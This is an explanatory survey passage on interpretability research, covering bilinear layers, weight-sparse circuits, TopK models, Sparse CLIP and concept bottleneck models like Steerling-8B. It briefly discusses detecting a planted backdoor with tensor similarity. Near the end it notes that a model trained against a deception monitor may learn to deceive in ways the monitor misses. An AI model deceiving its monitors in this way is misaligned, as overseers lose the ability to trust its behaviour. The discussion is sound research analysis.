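Replacing the MLPs in a language model with bilinear layers is fairly easy. Pearce and colleagues found that a small model with SwiGLU needed about 6% less data than a bilinear one to reach the same loss, though the two did equally well with the same training time. They also converted an existing model, TinyLlama, to bilinear layers by gradually removing the nonlinear function from its SwiGLU layers during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained without the change. χ-nets were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth at recognizing house numbers.

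Attention is a bigger obstacle. It normally turns scores into proportions with softmax, which isn't a polynomial because it uses exponentials and division. Bilinear attention instead calculates two sets of scores and multiplies them, which makes the attention output a polynomial of degree 5. Adding a bilinear MLP raises the degree to 10, and stacking two such blocks raises it to 100. Normalisation also involves division, so Dooms and colleagues used a version that becomes a fixed scaling factor after training, which they could absorb into the weights.

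In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained language models with about 500 million parameters. The version with bilinear attention and MLPs needed about 4% more data than the standard one to reach the same loss. It also had more parameters, and it normalised some vectors inside attention in a way that doesn't fit the algebra. Riggs estimates that the bilinear version is between 15% worse and 10% better than the standard one. In smaller models the bilinear versions did much worse, possibly because he had started from code tuned for softmax at that size.

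These results suggest that such models are practical to train, but analysing them can require a lot of memory. The χ-net algorithm needs memory proportional to the cube of the layer's width. At a width of 4,096, one tensor of that size would take about 275 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) discusses only three substantial works on interpretability. One of them, TensorLens, expresses an entire ordinary transformer as a single tensor. But that tensor changes with the input, so it isn't a single description of the model that holds for all texts.

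### Comparing two networks exactly

Algebra can also show whether two networks compute the same function, even if their weights differ. For instance, exchanging w and v in the neuron for x₁x₂ changes its matrix from [0 1; 0 0] to [0 0; 1 0], but the two matrices become identical once we make them symmetric.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, extend this idea to deep polynomial networks. Their tensor similarity is the cosine similarity between the symmetric tensors of two networks, calculated layer by layer without writing out the full tensors. It equals 1 exactly when the networks compute the same function on every input, up to a positive factor. Comparing outputs on a dataset can't establish this. Scores below 1 are harder to interpret because they depend on the chosen inner product. The one used in their experiments weights inputs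 as if they were Gaussian noise, which real images and texts don't resemble.

They tested it on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. They trained a house-number classifier to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. The backdoor worked 96% of the time. To see how clearly each measure separated versions of the model saved before and after the change, they subtracted the average similarity between the two groups from the average within each group.

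| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity revealed the change without using the trigger, and the result for "9" showed which output it affected. But the test requires clean versions of the model for comparison. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also say their evidence that the method can detect changes is more thorough than their evidence that it can find the components responsible. Their largest test was on a two-layer language model with attention but no MLPs, where tensor similarity distinguished stages of training that other measures did not separate.

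## Does training a model to be sparse make its parts understandable?

Bilinear layers can be decomposed exactly, but the algebra doesn't guarantee that the resulting parts match concepts people use. Another approach is to constrain training so that the model's own neurons become simpler. The usual constraint is sparsity, which can apply to weights or to activations. Sparse weights are mostly zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others, whatever the input. With sparse activations, only a few neurons are active on any one input, but each may connect to every neuron in the next layer.

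A small example shows why sparse weights might separate concepts. Suppose one neuron computes colour and another computes shape, and one later neuron uses the colour while another uses the shape. If colour and shape each have their own channel (one entry of the residual stream), four weights are enough, two for writing and two for reading. An ordinary model could just as well store colour plus shape in one channel and colour minus shape in another, but that takes eight weights because every neuron has to use both channels. A limit on the number of weights therefore favours separate channels.

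The limit on weights can also favour mixing concepts in one channel. If three later neurons all need colour plus shape, one shared channel takes five weights and two separate channels take eight. But the model uses this mixture, whereas an SAE can merge two concepts just because they often occur together.

### Keeping most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and usually reduced the number they kept gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

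A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again, because the optimiser still updates every weight. Suppose a matrix with four weights keeps only the two with the largest magnitudes, and its weights are now 0.8, −0.3, 0 and 0. If the next step changes them to 0.8, −0.2, 0.25 and 0.1, the third weight replaces the second.

These models also have mildly sparse activations, with about a quarter of the values nonzero at each point in a layer. A separate dense table records which token tends to follow which, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

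### Cutting out a circuit

Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by writing 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, and looking for the smallest circuit that could do each one. A circuit's nodes are single neurons, single entries of the vectors inside attention, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. Its edges are the nonzero weights between those nodes.

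The search, called pruning, works as follows:

1. Give every node a switch that either keeps it or removes it for all inputs and tokens.
2. Fix each removed node at its average value over the training data.
3. Adjust the switches to reduce the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. A switch has no useful gradient, so the search borrows the gradient of a smooth curve.
4. Choose the number of nodes so that the circuit just reaches a loss of 0.15, which means a probability of roughly 86% for the right answer.

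Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning jobs for each model and task to tune the settings. They also rescaled each circuit's output scores afterwards, and said it was unclear whether this was justified in general.

### Closing a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must also end with one, and the same goes for single quotes. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quote of either type. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
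2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote.
3. The head copies the quote's type to the last token. A positive value promotes a closing double quote, and a negative value promotes a single one.

Unlike an attribution graph, this circuit is a small network that can run on its own, including its nonlinear functions and attention. It covers the whole task, so researchers don't have to combine graphs from many prompts. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the connections as sufficient and necessary, meaning that the circuit can do the task alone and that removing it makes the model fail.

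The explanation is less complete outside the task. Only some of the nodes had a single meaning across all the training data. Holding the query constant on ordinary code did about 18% as much damage as removing it, so the query isn't quite constant there.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This method is weak on long lists, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The model should therefore close long nested lists with only one bracket, and it did. Both the circuit and the complete model made this mistake, as did dense models (those without the limit on weights) of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure in the original model is better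 evidence for the explanation than a low task loss.

The three circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted were favourable cases, chosen because they looked simple. Each took about a day of a researcher's time. Gao and colleagues could only partly explain the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code about equally well. For the same task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average.

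Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and better predictions, because training can choose from more possible connections. Gao and colleagues did not manage to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a matrix break up those blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that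 sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, even on specialised chips.

They therefore don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. They suggest training sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and looking for patterns that might also occur in dense models. They also suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with bridges that translate between their activations before every attention layer and MLP. Training rewards accurate translation, as well as correct predictions when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other.

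In a first test, Gao and colleagues changed the quote-type channel in a sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model write a colon instead of starting a new line, had a weaker effect.

Each bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so it brings back reconstruction error, and a circuit in the sparse model is only a hypothesis about the dense one. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) also object to the extra computing that sparse models and auxiliary networks need, and propose extracting circuits from a dense model by decomposing its weights.

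### Did pruning find the circuit or build one?

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program published a replication that casts doubt on the pruned circuits. The researcher trained sparse models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, and some did on the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop. The circuits also looked interpretable, but four tests suggested they didn't show what the original models did.

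The first test used a nonsense version of a pronoun task. The real task was to continue a phrase such as "when Leo ran," with "he" or "she", depending on the name. In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit with over 95% accuracy. It used about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task at a similar loss, but the search had produced a behaviour that there was no reason to expect from the original model.

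In another test, one attention head in the original model attended strongly to the name. The pruned circuit had no nodes for determining where to attend, so the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the nodes it kept were nearly inactive on everything except names. Anyone reading this circuit would miss an important step in the original computation.

Pruning could also change a node's meaning. One node was positive on men's names in the original model but negative on women's names after pruning. Another detected questions in the pruned circuit but not in the original model.

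The last test checked whether the circuits generalised like the original model. Each prompt mentioned two people, and the right pronoun matched the first person's gender. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both people had the same gender, this shortcut always failed, while the original model was right 81% of the time. The researcher pruned the model 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right answer almost no probability when the genders matched, so they must have used the shortcut.

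Normalisation explains part of the problem. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, while the rest of the model adds 3 in an unrelated direction. If normalisation rescales the total to length 1, the right answer gets

1/√(1² + 3²) ≈ 0.32.

If pruning keeps only one of the ten nodes and sets everything else to zero, the right answer gets 1, so the circuit looks more confident than the model even though it has a tenth of the signal. When the researcher fixed the rescaling factor at its value in the original model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in a smaller one, so fixing the factor wasn't a complete solution.

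These results don't show that OpenAI's circuits are wrong, because the replication used different models and tasks, and set removed nodes to zero instead of their average. The researcher chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The researcher also criticises the pruning method, but leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile.

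Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits aren't fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. This stricter test requires a circuit to keep working when an irrelevant node is given any value it takes in the training data, and when values that the explanation treats as equivalent are swapped. In their early experiments, the first requirement alone was much harder to meet than the test using ablation with averages. They defended using averages by arguing that unnatural values should harm a circuit much more often than help it. That is plausible for nodes removed at random, but pruning searches for the removals that give the lowest loss, so it can find the rare ones that help, as it did in the nonsense task.

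Their check that the model fails without the circuit is more useful because it shows that the nodes matter in the original model, but it can't show that they do the same job there. The prediction about long lists does test the mechanism, and so would adversarial ablation, which VPD uses.

### One weight at a time

A circuit explains what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) instead tried to explain single weights across the whole training distribution.

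They set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is a speech verb", each written as a small program. To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't.

Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.002, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it only everywhere else instead leaves a rise of 0.009, the remaining text accounts for 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

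The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed. In the last column, a rule passed only if its average score over ten new samples of text was reliably high.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
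| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the ICML 2026 workshop version, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones in its abstract, which matches the middle column. The stricter test lowers all the figures but makes the relative gap much wider. The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Of these, the sparse model has a rate about six times higher.

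Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the strict test. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss passed. A successful rule explains when a weight matters, but not what it computes. As with any ablation, redundancy can also hide a weight's effect.

### Language models with few active neurons

Activation sparsity takes much less compute than weight sparsity, because the weights can stay dense. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule from TopK SAEs inside the model. At the end of every layer except the last two, which stay dense, the model keeps only the 64 largest of up to 2,048 values and passes them directly to the next layer. To make training easier, the model starts dense and phases in the restriction over the first fifth of training.

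Takahashi and colleagues conclude that this doesn't materially harm performance, but in their own results performance drops a lot. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Width | Layers | Perplexity | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,024 | 24 | 11.76 | 56.3% |
| Dense | 2,048 | 8 | 11.22 | 58.1% |
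| Dense | 2,048 | 24 | 9.33 | 64.1% |
| TopK | 2,048 | 24 | 11.63 | 32.6% |

The TopK model predicted text slightly worse than a dense model with a third as many layers, and did far worse on the science questions. On some other tests, the two models scored similarly or the TopK model did better. The accuracy figures may be unreliable, because several rows in the paper's supplementary tables are identical for different settings, which suggests copying errors.

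The neurons became more selective, each responding to a narrower range of tokens than neurons in the dense model. But Heap and colleagues found that latents in random models are selective too, so selectivity isn't enough to show that a neuron represents a learned concept.

Takahashi and colleagues also amplified single neurons while the model wrote a story. With a neuron for "work" amplified, the model wrote about a power plant and engines. With a neuron for numbers amplified, it wrote little more than a string of number words. They describe the model's interpretability as comparable to that of SAEs, but they didn't train any SAEs for comparison.

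The clearest advantage of sparse training over SAEs is that researchers can follow a single neuron through training. SAEs trained on successive versions of a model can learn different latents, which researchers then have to match up. In the TopK model, neuron 894 kept its position throughout. It responded selectively to "work" first in the early layers and later in nearly all of them.

*Sparse Transformer* gives a better-controlled test of interpretability. The model is small, was trained on children's stories, and applies TopK only inside its MLPs, leaving the residual stream dense. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, with 8 active at a time. A language model labelled 100 random neurons and used the labels to predict whether each neuron was active in new passages.

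| Model | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dense, with the same loss | 0.605 |
| Dense, with the same number of neurons | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 0.866 |

Guessing would score 0.5. The dense model with the same number of neurons did much worse, so width alone can't explain the improvement. However, the test favoured passages where the neuron was strongly active, so it provides less evidence about weak activations.

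The sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as the dense one to reach the same loss. Across 35 models, the loss roughly followed

1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where K is the number of active neurons and M is the number of neurons divided by 256, the width of the residual stream. According to this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many neurons for the same loss. Nobody knows whether this holds for much larger models.

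Small circuits were often enough to reproduce single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98, and 11 neurons alone reproduced 95% of that. Removing those neurons from the full model left about 20% of the original probability, so other neurons could produce part of the prediction without them. The search that found these circuits sets unused neurons to zero, so the replication's criticisms may apply to them too.

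### Sparse CLIP

CLIP turns images and captions into vectors. Training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of other pairs apart. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) changes only the last step of computing these vectors. It widens them from 768 to 55,296 entries and uses ReLU to replace negative entries with zero.

This makes the vectors sparse without a penalty on activity. If no entry can be negative, two vectors have a dot product of zero only when they share no active entries, so training has to give unrelated pairs mostly different active entries to keep them apart. If negative entries were allowed, vectors could use the same entries and still have a dot product of zero, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do.

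| Measure | Dense | Sparse: 0.66% active | Sparse: 0.47% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| General image classification | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Fine-grained classification | 80.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

Sparsity didn't hurt general classification, but it made the model worse at matching images with captions. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse vectors concentrate on the main subject of an image, while captions often mention several. The wider last step also makes the image encoder 14% larger, and they don't know how much the extra size contributed to the accuracy. In smaller experiments, widening the vector without ReLU didn't help.

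To compare interpretability, they measured the similarity among images that activate the same feature. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the sparse models scored 0.549 and 0.559, two published SAEs scored 0.519 and 0.521, and the baseline for the dataset was 0.485. The comparison is only suggestive, because the SAEs came from different CLIP models.

Most Sparse CLIP features respond to both images and words, whereas earlier SAEs trained on CLIP's shared space found mostly features for one or the other. Training compares the representations of images and captions entry by entry, which directly encourages the model to use the same entry for both. Features that respond to words are also easy to label, because researchers can see which words activate them most.

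However, only the final vector is sparse. The layers that produce it are as dense as before, so labelled features may show what CLIP detects in an image but not how it detects it.

### When the units belong to the model

The value of an SAE latent can differ from how much of the feature is present, as in the triangle example. A unit that training builds into the model doesn't have this problem, because if its value is 1/2, later layers receive 1/2. There is also no reconstruction error, and ablating the unit removes exactly what it contributed.

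Absorption also means something different in a model trained to be sparse. Suppose a TopK model learns one unit for border collies and another for all other dogs. This division is how the model stores dogs, whereas in an SAE it could be an artefact of the sparsity penalty. Labelling the second unit "dog" would still be wrong. Unlike models that pass their output through named concepts, most sparse models learn without concept labels, so people or other models have to label the units afterwards.

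Units can also still mix concepts. Gao and colleagues found that in their sparse models, especially on harder tasks, a concept was often spread across several nodes that also had other functions. Some nodes carried information in their exact value as well as in whether they were active. One Sparse CLIP feature responds to both dog roses and rose hips.

A unit's meaning can also change during training, so a label given at one stage may be wrong at a later one. Another Sparse CLIP feature responded first to goatee beards, then to the actor Ryan Gosling and finally to the footballer David Beckham.

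Training a sparse model again produces a new model, whose neurons may have different functions. Accurate descriptions of the two models could therefore differ, whereas conflicting SAE descriptions of a single model can't both be right. If the neurons did differ, researchers would have to label each model separately and couldn't assume that a circuit in one exists in the other. The 35 models in the *Sparse Transformer* collection all share one random seed, so comparing them can't show how much the neurons would differ between runs with different seeds.

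## Does passing a model's output through named concepts make its explanations true?

Unlike most sparse models, a concept bottleneck model starts with a human-written list of named concepts. It predicts how strongly each concept is present, then calculates its output from those predictions. A bird classifier, for example, might predict "hooked beak" and "yellow breast" before it predicts the species.

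Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models for classification in 2020. Each training example is labelled with its concepts and the correct answer, and training penalises errors in both. In the original version, the output is a weighted sum of the concept values, so readers can see what each concept contributed. A fixed list of concepts can't cover everything in a text or an image, so in 2024 Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues added unlabelled concepts alongside the labelled ones. Ismail is a co-founder of Guide Labs, whose language model Steerling-8B uses both kinds.

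### Leakage

A concept's value can carry information beyond what its name describes. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose a concept named "sports" has the value 0.9 for articles about men's sports and 0.8 for articles about women's sports. Both values correctly indicate sports, but a later step that calculates 10 × value − 8.5 produces 0.5 for the first group and −0.5 for the second. The output can therefore depend on gender even though no concept is named "gender".

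Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also uses sports and gender as its example. It points out that the contribution of "sports" would still be correct, because changing its value would change the output by the predicted amount, and that only the name would be incomplete.

Leakage arises because training for good outputs favours any useful information in the concept values, including information that the concept names don't describe. Koh and colleagues trained the concept predictor separately and trained the next step on the true labels. Each label is 0 or 1, so it can't carry extra information in the way that the difference between 0.9 and 0.8 can. The drawback is that the next step is never trained on predicted values, which are its only input once the model is in use.

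Guide Labs tested a compromise on two models with about 1.5 billion parameters each. Both started with true labels and gradually switched to their own predictions, but one kept using true labels half the time while the other stopped using them completely. A language model then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the words that each concept promoted most fitted the concept's name. The average was about 3.7 for the model that kept some true labels and about 2.6 for the other. The two models predicted text equally well, so measuring that accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

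This is consistent with leakage but doesn't measure it directly, because the rating covers the words a concept promotes, not the information in its value. A direct test would be to try to predict gender from the value of "sports" using only articles about sports.

### How Steerling-8B works

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), presented the model as the first that can trace any token it generates to its input, to concepts people understand and to its training data. In June the company launched a platform built on the model (Plant and Guo, *Introducing Clarity*, 2026), so nearly all the published results come from a company with a product to sell.

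The model has four parts:

- The backbone is a 32-layer network that learns by filling in hidden words and generates text in blocks. For each token it produces an activation h with 4,096 entries.
- The known concepts are 33,732 named topics, styles and other properties. Each has a value between 0 and 1, which a small network calculates from h, and a direction learned in training.
- The discovered concepts are another 101,196 values and directions, which the model learns without labels.
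- The correction term ε is whatever remains of h after subtracting the other two parts.

To keep explanations short, the final version uses at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts per token.

Guide Labs automated the labeling of its training set because a trillion tokens are too many to label by hand. It had a language model tag 44 million short passages, grouped the 14 million distinct tags into concepts, and trained another model to label the whole training set. On a test sample, an AI judge gave these labels an average relevance of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 meant that the concept was at least minimally present.

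Training combines four losses:

- The language modelling loss penalises wrong guesses about hidden words.
- The concept loss compares the values of the known concepts with the labels.
- The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what the correctly labelled known concepts leave out of h.
- The independence loss penalises linear correlation between the known and the discovered parts.

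Training also randomly deletes some of the correction term, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, so the model can't fully rely on it.

Most labels apply to a whole passage. The concept loss therefore uses the probability that the concept occurs at least once,

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…,

where k₁, k₂ and so on are its values at each token. If a passage has 150 tokens and the value is 0.02 at every one, this comes to 95%. A model can satisfy the label without locating the concept at all. Guide Labs later added a much smaller dataset with labels for single tokens.

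### From concepts to a word's score

A language model gives every possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities. In Steerling, the score of a word y is

k₁(K₁·W_y) + k₂(K₂·W_y) + … + u₁(U₁·W_y) + … + ε·W_y.

Here kᵢ and Kᵢ are the value and direction of a known concept, uⱼ and Uⱼ are those of a discovered one, and W_y is the vector the model uses to produce y. Each term is one concept's contribution.

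Suppose two known concepts, "football" and "planning", have values 0.9 and 0.2, and one discovered concept has value 0.5. Their dot products with W_y, in that order, are 3, 2 and 1 for the word "goal" and −1, 4 and 1 for "plan".

| Part | Contribution to "goal" | Contribution to "plan" |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 2.7 | −0.9 |
| Planning | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Discovered concept | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correction term | 0.4 | 0.2 |
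| Total | 4.0 | 0.6 |

The probability ratio between two words depends on the difference between their scores, so "goal" is about 30 times as likely as "plan" (e^3.4). The discovered concept adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't affect this ratio. If we set football to zero and leave everything else unchanged, the scores become 1.3 and 1.5, and "plan" becomes slightly more likely. We can calculate this from the table without running the model again.

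Removing football also raised the score of "plan", because football had been lowering it. Guide Labs saw the same effect when it subtracted a concept for publishing and unrelated words such as "problem" became more likely. Steerling therefore suppresses a concept by subtracting only its positive contributions. This is sensible for controlling text, but it differs from removing the concept from the sum.

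### Why the sum is always exact

The correction term is defined as whatever the other two parts leave out of h, like the error e of an SAE, so the three parts always add up to h, even if the concept values are wrong. When nothing is edited, Steerling's output is exactly what the same backbone would produce without the concept module.

If the module had given football a value of 0.1 instead of 0.9, football would contribute 0.3 to "goal" instead of 2.7, the correction term would contribute 2.8 instead of 0.4, and the total would still be 4.0. Edits change the output only if the correction term keeps its old value. If the model recalculated the term after an edit, the term would restore whatever the edit had removed.

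*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier, stricter design that left out the correction term, so the whole output had to come from concepts. The paper reports almost the same accuracy as for models without concepts. Guide Labs later compared versions with and without the term at 1.5 billion parameters. Removing it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, from about 36% to 31%, where guessing scores 25%. The later experiment is better evidence that the strict design reduces accuracy, because it isolates the effect of the term.

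Guide Labs calls the term a small correction in its code release. The company measures its size by adding up the absolute contributions of the three parts. In the final model, the known and discovered concepts together account for 87.6% of the total. This figure doesn't show how much passes through named concepts, because it combines them with the discovered ones. Using absolute values also hides cancellation. If the known concepts add 10 to a score, the discovered ones subtract 10 and the correction term adds 1, the concepts account for 20/21, or 95%, of the total, even though they cancel out and the net score comes from the correction term.

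Guide Labs also says the module avoids superposition because every concept has its own direction. But 134,928 directions can't all be at right angles in 4,096 dimensions. As in the triangle example, when concepts overlap, different sets of contributions can add up to exactly the same score. Only the labels and the other training losses favour one set over another.

### Do the names fit?

In a human study of the concept list, people saw only the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. They judged the concept recognisable in 55% of responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. In a second round, people rated how well different names fit 34 concepts. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, names suggested by other people scored 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts scored 2.72 or less.

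The automatic names are about as good as human ones. But the words came from the labelled training passages, not from Steerling, so the study tests only whether the list makes sense to people. Steerling could still associate an entry with something else.

Three quarters of Steerling's concepts had no name during training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names these "discovered" concepts, such as British spelling and "you" in six languages, from the words they promote, as researchers do for some SAE latents. On a coherence score calculated from the model, most discovered concepts scored 0.20–0.30, while most of the concepts that already had names scored 0.35–0.45. An AI judge rated the two groups about equally crisp. For the discovered concepts, the bottleneck offers no better guarantee of a correct name than an SAE does.

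### What happens before the bottleneck

The concept module comes after all 32 layers of the backbone, so the exact sum covers only the last step. If the concept "football" raised the score of "goal", we know by how much, but not why the backbone made "football" active. Guide Labs accepts this limit and says its guarantee covers specified questions about attribution, not every neuron and attention head.

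To estimate which input words mattered, the company averages gradients along a line from a "hidden word" marker to the actual word. The marker is a reasonable starting point because it appeared constantly in training, but the points between it and the word are mixtures of the two that did not appear in training.

The link to training data is even weaker. Steerling converts its activations to match those of a separate model, then retrieves training passages whose representations resemble that of the output. Guide Labs says this shows similarity, not influence, but that qualification is easy to miss in the claim that the model can trace its output to its training data.

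### The company's results

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Open models of similar size ranged from 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B, and Guide Labs says these models used 2 to 16 times as much computing. A model with a concept module can therefore be useful, but we can't tell from these scores how much the module lowers performance, because the other models also differ in their data and training.

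The scaling experiments are better for that purpose because they compare the same kinds of backbone with and without the module. Guide Labs concludes that the module adds a small, fixed penalty. But in its fits, loss falls faster with the module than without it, which implies that large enough models with concepts would reach a lower loss than those without. The company's own explanation, that the concept list hinders small models most, is more plausible. The list makes up about 89% of the parameters at the smallest size and 4% at 8 billion, so the fits may mostly reflect this handicap shrinking as models grow. The best fit predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, but the actual loss was 2.72.

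Guide Labs reports a loss of 0.002 for concept detection. The labelling model assigned only about 8 of the 33,732 concepts to each test passage. If the reported loss is an average per concept, as its size suggests, even a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.0023. A measure that focuses on the concepts actually present would be much more informative.

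The interpretability measures, including the share of the output that passed through concepts, improved with more compute in the small models. But in the large model, the known and discovered parts became more entangled in the last third of the main training run, and Guide Labs changed the independence loss for the 150 billion tokens of further training that followed.

In the steering test, an AI judge gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed a chosen concept and one for its quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average scores, which is low if either average is low.

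| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The first three rows are for the model before further training, when about a third of the concepts never became active however strongly Guide Labs pushed them. Further training rewarded the model for responding to such pushes. This improved the results, but only to about the level that a simple prompt achieved with the earlier version.

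These scores also don't test the exact sum, because steering adds a concept's direction inside the backbone, and later layers process it in ways the sum doesn't describe.

### Tests from outside the company

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B without its training code, so outsiders can't easily repeat the comparisons between training methods, but they can test the finished model. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested it by replacing the concept values it predicted with chosen ones, and also tested other methods on the language model Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Overall, it concludes that mechanistic methods can't correct a language model's errors even when the internal representations are nearly perfect.

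The paper describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, but only about 8% of them belong to medicine. The Steerling release was also a base model that, unlike Qwen, had not been trained to follow instructions, which could partly explain any poor results. Such results would count against the practical claim that a user can find the responsible concept and fix the answer. They would not contradict the exact sum, because a mistake can arise in the backbone and affect many concepts at once.

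### Training a model to look interpretable

In *simulus shortform*, the pseudonymous critic simulus described Steerling as basically a diffusion language model with an SAE before its output. Simulus argued that training the concept values to match labels could make the model appear interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. This argument reflects a wider warning against training a model on the results of a tool meant to monitor it. For example, if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor detects deception, the model may learn to deceive in ways the monitor misses.

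The best reply is that Steerling's concepts lie on the path to the output, so changing one while holding the rest fixed changes the score by exactly the predicted amount. The labels also describe the topics and style of ordinary text, not how well the model behaves, so training puts little pressure on the model to encode information where the labels miss it.

This answers only part of the objection. The correction term makes up for any error in the concept values, so an unedited output doesn't depend on whether those values are right. The concept values are tied to the computation only because training pushes the backbone to work without the correction term. How well this worked has to be measured, and the 87.6% figure is too crude a measure. The warning about monitors would apply more directly if developers rewarded a model for using some concepts and avoiding others, as Guide Labs proposes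 for future work.

### Adding named concepts to an SAE

Researchers can also add named concepts to an existing model. A team from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the University of California, San Diego developed a concept-bottleneck SAE to do this. They score each latent in an ordinary SAE for how interpretable it is and how well it steers the model. They remove the weak latents, then add units for concepts that the user wants and the remaining latents don't cover, such as "striped" or "feathered" for pictures of animals. They train the new units to match those concepts, restore the accuracy lost by the removal and steer well.

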